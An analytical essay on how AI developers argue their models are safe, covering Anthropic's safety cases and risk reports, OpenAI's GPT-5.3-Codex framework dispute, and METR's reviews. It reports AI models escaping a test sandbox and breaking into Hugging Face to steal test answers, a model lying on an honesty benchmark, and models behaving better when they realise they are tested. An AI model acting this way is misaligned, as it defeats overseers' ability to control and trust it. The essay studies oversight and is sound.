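When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, Holden Karnofsky worked on a staff report explaining to the board and the public why the safeguards met the company's standard. In a personal essay of February 2026, he recalls that the staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, and that putting it in one place showed them where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy.

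The report also affected later decisions. When staff discussed exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that added risk without forbidding them. But the filters stayed off on the contractor platforms for eleven months after the launch, so the report evidently didn't lead anyone to close that gap sooner.

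Karnofsky describes a very different effect at the higher thresholds, which concerned novel weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. As most people understood the old policy, the company would then have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

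Both cases involved the same company and policy, but an unwelcome finding had different consequences in each. Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 standard by building better filters, which was hard but possible, whereas the higher thresholds left it no option but something close to a pause. This suggests that authors examine their own case more honestly when the consequences of losing the argument are manageable. Karnofsky is only one witness, and he had been pushing to replace the old policy for about a year, so he had a reason to stress its faults. But few employees gain by admitting that their company's safety findings came under pressure, which makes that part of his account more credible.

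### Objections from Greenblatt and Mowshowitz

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to asking researchers to write safety cases because he expects that having to argue that a model is safe will harm their judgment. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risks, so he would rather researchers collected evidence that people on every side could use. He also worries about tests that are useful only in a safety case, because a good result would go into the document but a bad one wouldn't change what anybody does.

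Greenblatt doubts that a missing safety case would stop a company either. In an earlier essay he estimated that if a leading company built AI that outperformed top human experts within four years, it would have a less than 20 percent chance of writing a strong enough case, meaning one that showed a total existential risk of about 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime. The main obstacle is scheming. Even if all the evidence on scheming looked favorable, which he thought unlikely, he might still put its probability at about 3 percent. The company would then need to cut the risk twelvefold, for example by monitoring the model closely. He expected every company to go ahead without such a case, and he thought the more responsible ones probably should, since they could use their models to reduce the dangers from others.

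If Greenblatt is right, developers who are required to argue for a favorable conclusion will mostly do so, but with weak reasons. Validity arguments are less prone to this problem because they can support the conclusion that a model is dangerous. But a developer that wants to avoid safeguards will still be tempted to interpret the score as placing the model below the threshold that requires them.

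In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He argues that a company can always write a case that convinces itself if doing so matters enough to it. He wouldn't trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to grade their own arguments either. He concedes that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it, and he offers no solution.

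Mowshowitz also tried the method on a real example, Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic made four claims:

- its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals;
- its tests had found none;
- the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests;
- the model had limited ability to reason in secret or act alone.

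Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but thought it rested mostly on the last two claims, which will weaken as models improve. He doubted that Anthropic would stop believing its argument at the same point he would. His criticism also supports the view that written arguments test claims, because he could identify which claims the conclusion mostly depended on only because Anthropic had written them all down.

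### How OpenAI read its own safety framework

A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows what can happen when the developer interprets both the evidence and the rule. OpenAI had classed the coding model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table of the safeguards required at each level, which for High cybersecurity ability include safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. That entry has no further condition. But the column beside it, which describes the risk, refers to models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A second table also links long-range autonomy with High abilities where it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards.

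In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized this wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both abilities, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and, as a result, California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".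 OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The critics' reading of the safeguards list is better than OpenAI's, and most people would look at that list to find out what OpenAI had promised. A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger such safeguards. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document.

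OpenAI's evidence was the weaker part of its position. On its own reading, that position depended on the claim that the model fell below a threshold for long-range autonomy, but OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no robust test and no settled threshold for that ability. The results in the card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a benchmark from the security company Irregular. A validity argument would have had to explain why these results put the model below a threshold that OpenAI had not settled.

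OpenAI also disclosed that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against misalignment. These disclosures let outsiders find the problem and gave critics much of their evidence. But no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project's side.

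The question came up again that July in a more serious form. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped a locked-down test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the security test they were taking. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. That doesn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same, but OpenAI could hardly use its February defense for the newer models.

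Several critics thought the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the policy, but he accepted that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. When Nolan's article appeared on July 25, OpenAI had not answered whether the models were Critical and had promised a technical report after its review.

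A clear limit doesn't guarantee that a developer will apply it to every model. According to Gallagher, xAI published a limit in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the honesty benchmark MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### What safety engineers would change

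Some reformers think the problem is how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. Feakins and colleagues (March 2026) point out that engineers start a safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, assess and control each one, and monitor what remains. AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished, and to justify release on the grounds that tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers test against bird strikes but trust mainly because of decisions made throughout design to reduce the chance of harm.

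A developer that applied this approach to the 200-question biology test would start before training the model. It might consider removing hazardous material from the training data, record its decision and reasons, and later test whether any removal had worked. The score of 58 percent would then be one item in a record of how the company had tried to control the danger.

Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. A validity argument has to supply that connection. Feakins and colleagues see Greenblatt's complaint as similar to an old one among safety engineers, who use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a system. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development,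 which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

This is a fair reply to the charge that all safety cases start from the answer, but it doesn't show that AI companies would do better with the engineers' method. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in hazardous industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers abandon those industries' techniques. But Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote the review that called the evidence for safety cases poor. The reform might therefore make AI safety cases more faithful to a method whose benefits nobody has measured. It would also be harder to apply, since AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior.

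Buhl and colleagues considered the charge of false assurance in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024). They acknowledge criticisms that an adequate safety case is very difficult to produce or review, and that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. They respond that practitioners mostly find safety cases effective, and that a written argument exposes hidden assumptions and helps people see where they disagree. They also grant that fixed rules are easier to enforce and cheaper to follow. The practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in the older industries. The point about disagreements has better support, because Mowshowitz's reading of the sabotage argument is an example. Buhl and colleagues add that governments would have to set up a body with the expertise to review the cases, so their defense also depends on a competent reviewer.

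### Why some now prefer risk reports

Risk reports are one answer to the pressure Karnofsky described, because they don't have to find the risk acceptable. He expects authors to be more honest when their conclusions don't trigger drastic penalties. Greenblatt also prefers risk reports, partly because he expects companies won't be able to write convincing safety cases. Joshua Clymer, the safety case researcher, adds that safety cases set a much stricter condition for AI development to proceed, which makes it harder to win political support for them.

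Risk reports do seem able to contain unwelcome conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Constantin reports, and disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters in the same document. In November it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which under the old policy could have required a pause or slowdown. This would be expected under Karnofsky's theory, but also if Anthropic's research had simply sped up, and investors may have been glad to hear it.

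The disadvantage of risk reports is that they don't stop releases. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's new policy has no check that a model must pass before release. Full reports come out every three to six months, while by his count new models come out about every two months. Anthropic promises to publish an update to the last report when it releases a significant new model. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy's text forces the reports to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and embarrass the companies that write poor ones.

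This suggests that a validity requirement should separate estimating a risk from deciding how to respond to it. A developer could report a 30 percent chance that its model would meaningfully help a novice, and someone else would decide which safeguards that calls for. The developer would still know that a higher figure would probably mean costlier safeguards, but it would no longer have to choose between claiming safety and shutting down.

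### What outside reviewers have disputed

Anthropic has received the most detailed published reviews, mainly from METR. In the first of these, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A team inside Anthropic wrote a separate review. The report's authors largely agreed with both sets of criticisms and published the report before settling the remaining disagreements.

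METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6 in March and again accepted the conclusion. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. The model may have behaved better because it realized it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehavior that was found by other means. METR concluded that similar behavior might remain undetected and that several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

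The harshest review, published that May, covers Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The model had reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the results would have looked unanimously reassuring.

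Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question was under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five of the 16 participants still chose something other than the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also objected to the reasoning based on the survey, because progress could speed up dangerously if a model did all the engineering and experiments, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

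METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest" to its description of the question, so it wrote a second version of its review that allowed for these corrections. They would remove two of METR's criticisms, but METR still judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic has narrowed claims in other reports too. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team (testers who attack a system to find weaknesses) had tested only one key component of a monitoring system.

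The table lists six developer arguments that outsiders have reviewed in public.

| Argument under review | Main dispute | Reviewers' verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Criticisms with which Anthropic largely agreed | Agreed |
| Anthropic: sabotage by Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Whether the alignment tests could catch hidden problems | Agreed |
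| Anthropic: automated research by Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The staff survey and the reasoning based on it | Agreed, but because of other evidence |
| Anthropic: automated research (August 2026) | Whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress | Agreed that risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |
| Anthropic: novel weapons and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Heavy reliance on a few experts | Agreed that the model was probably below the threshold |
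| Google DeepMind: inability to scheme | A claim broader than the evidence, and a fault in the logic | Recommended a narrower claim |

None of the reviewers rejected a developer's overall conclusion outright, though the DeepMind review came close.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is less reassuring than it looks, because METR did not rely only on Anthropic's argument. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim about automated research if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its own tests helped to change its mind, as did months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky field. METR's conclusion about sabotage also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from public use is not available before a release. The conclusions may well have been right, but the written arguments could have been too weak to justify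 the decision when Anthropic made it.

Outside review and its publication have also not been guaranteed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it requested no redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could order an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report. An outsider can instead write the assessment, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. An outside author has no product to defend, but still depends on the companies for access to the facts.

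### When an AI model drafts the argument

Language models make long documents quick to write, and reviewing one of these arguments already takes a long time. METR began its official review of the automated research section on March 6, 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and published on May 8. Reviewing this one section of a 104-page report took nine weeks, about as long as the gap between model releases by Mowshowitz's count.

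Suppose a validity argument contains 20 claims and a reviewer needs five hours to check each one, or 100 hours in total. If an AI model helps the developer expand the document to 100 claims and the reviewer still has only 100 hours, the reviewer can check just 20 of them. A single fatal flaw at a random place in the document would then have an 80 percent chance of going unchecked.

Automated drafting could also remove the benefit Karnofsky described, which came from people collecting the facts and noticing what was missing. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog joked that Anthropic's new policy amounted to a duty to write more text periodically, "using Claude of course". If the model under review drafts its own case, a reviewer also has to consider whether it left something out.

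AI can also help the reviewer. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software agents and one researcher found about four-fifths as many broken problems as the human engineers did. Checking a coding problem is easier than judging whether a biology test resembles real laboratory work, so the audit shows only that some routine checking can be automated. A regulator could also limit the problem directly by capping the length of the main argument.

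### What separates a working requirement from a form

Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. The cases suggest five features that would make a template more useful, although few of these features have been properly tested.

Developers should have to set their standard of evidence before they run a test. OpenAI had no settled threshold for long-range autonomy when it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show it, and Anthropic's survey couldn't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 40 percent one. Someone reading the plans in advance could have spotted both problems. Anthropic tried setting its tests long in advance but gave up because they went out of date. Filing the standard with a reviewer shortly before each test might avoid that, but it is untested as a regulatory requirement for AI.

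The developer should also state what result would refute its claim. Five of the 16 Anthropic employees who were asked gave a worrying first answer, yet the company kept its claim. If it had announced beforehand that four such answers would require a larger study, it could not have settled the matter with a few follow-up conversations. This rule would also expose the tests that bother Greenblatt, because a developer would have to admit that no result would change its plans. The EU Code partly adopts the rule by requiring signatories to name the conditions under which their justification for a release would no longer hold. The Code is too new for anyone to know whether this requirement changes decisions.

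Someone outside the company needs the power to reject the argument. METR could call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but its opinion had no effect on whether the model stayed on sale. In the Nimrod case, an independent adviser had to sign off the work but did so without reading it, so the power only helps if the reviewer uses it. British offshore regulators have long been able to refuse a safety case, though their record doesn't show how much that power contributed to safety. The power is untested for AI threshold claims. Mowshowitz's fear of an arbitrary government veto is a good reason to make the reviewer publicly explain each rejection.

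A failed argument should have consequences that the developer can bear. Gallagher puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which is too little to deter much when a company is valued at $730 billion, as OpenAI was. Karnofsky's account suggests that the threat of a pause can be too severe, because it gives everyone a reason to avoid the finding that would trigger it. Keeping an existing safeguard in place until the argument succeeds falls between these extremes. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision is the closest thing to a trial of this approach, and the evidence that it made the authors more candid comes mainly from one of them.

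The length of the file should depend on the risk. OpenAI admitted deep inside a long system card that it lacked a robust test of autonomy. A two-page summary listing the claim, the threshold, the evidence and the result that would refute the claim would have had a blank space for the threshold. A longer file makes sense when a score is close to a dangerous threshold, if the reviewer gets more time to read it. Haddon-Cave wanted short, proportionate safety cases after Nimrod, but no AI regulator has tested whether shorter files help reviewers find more mistakes.
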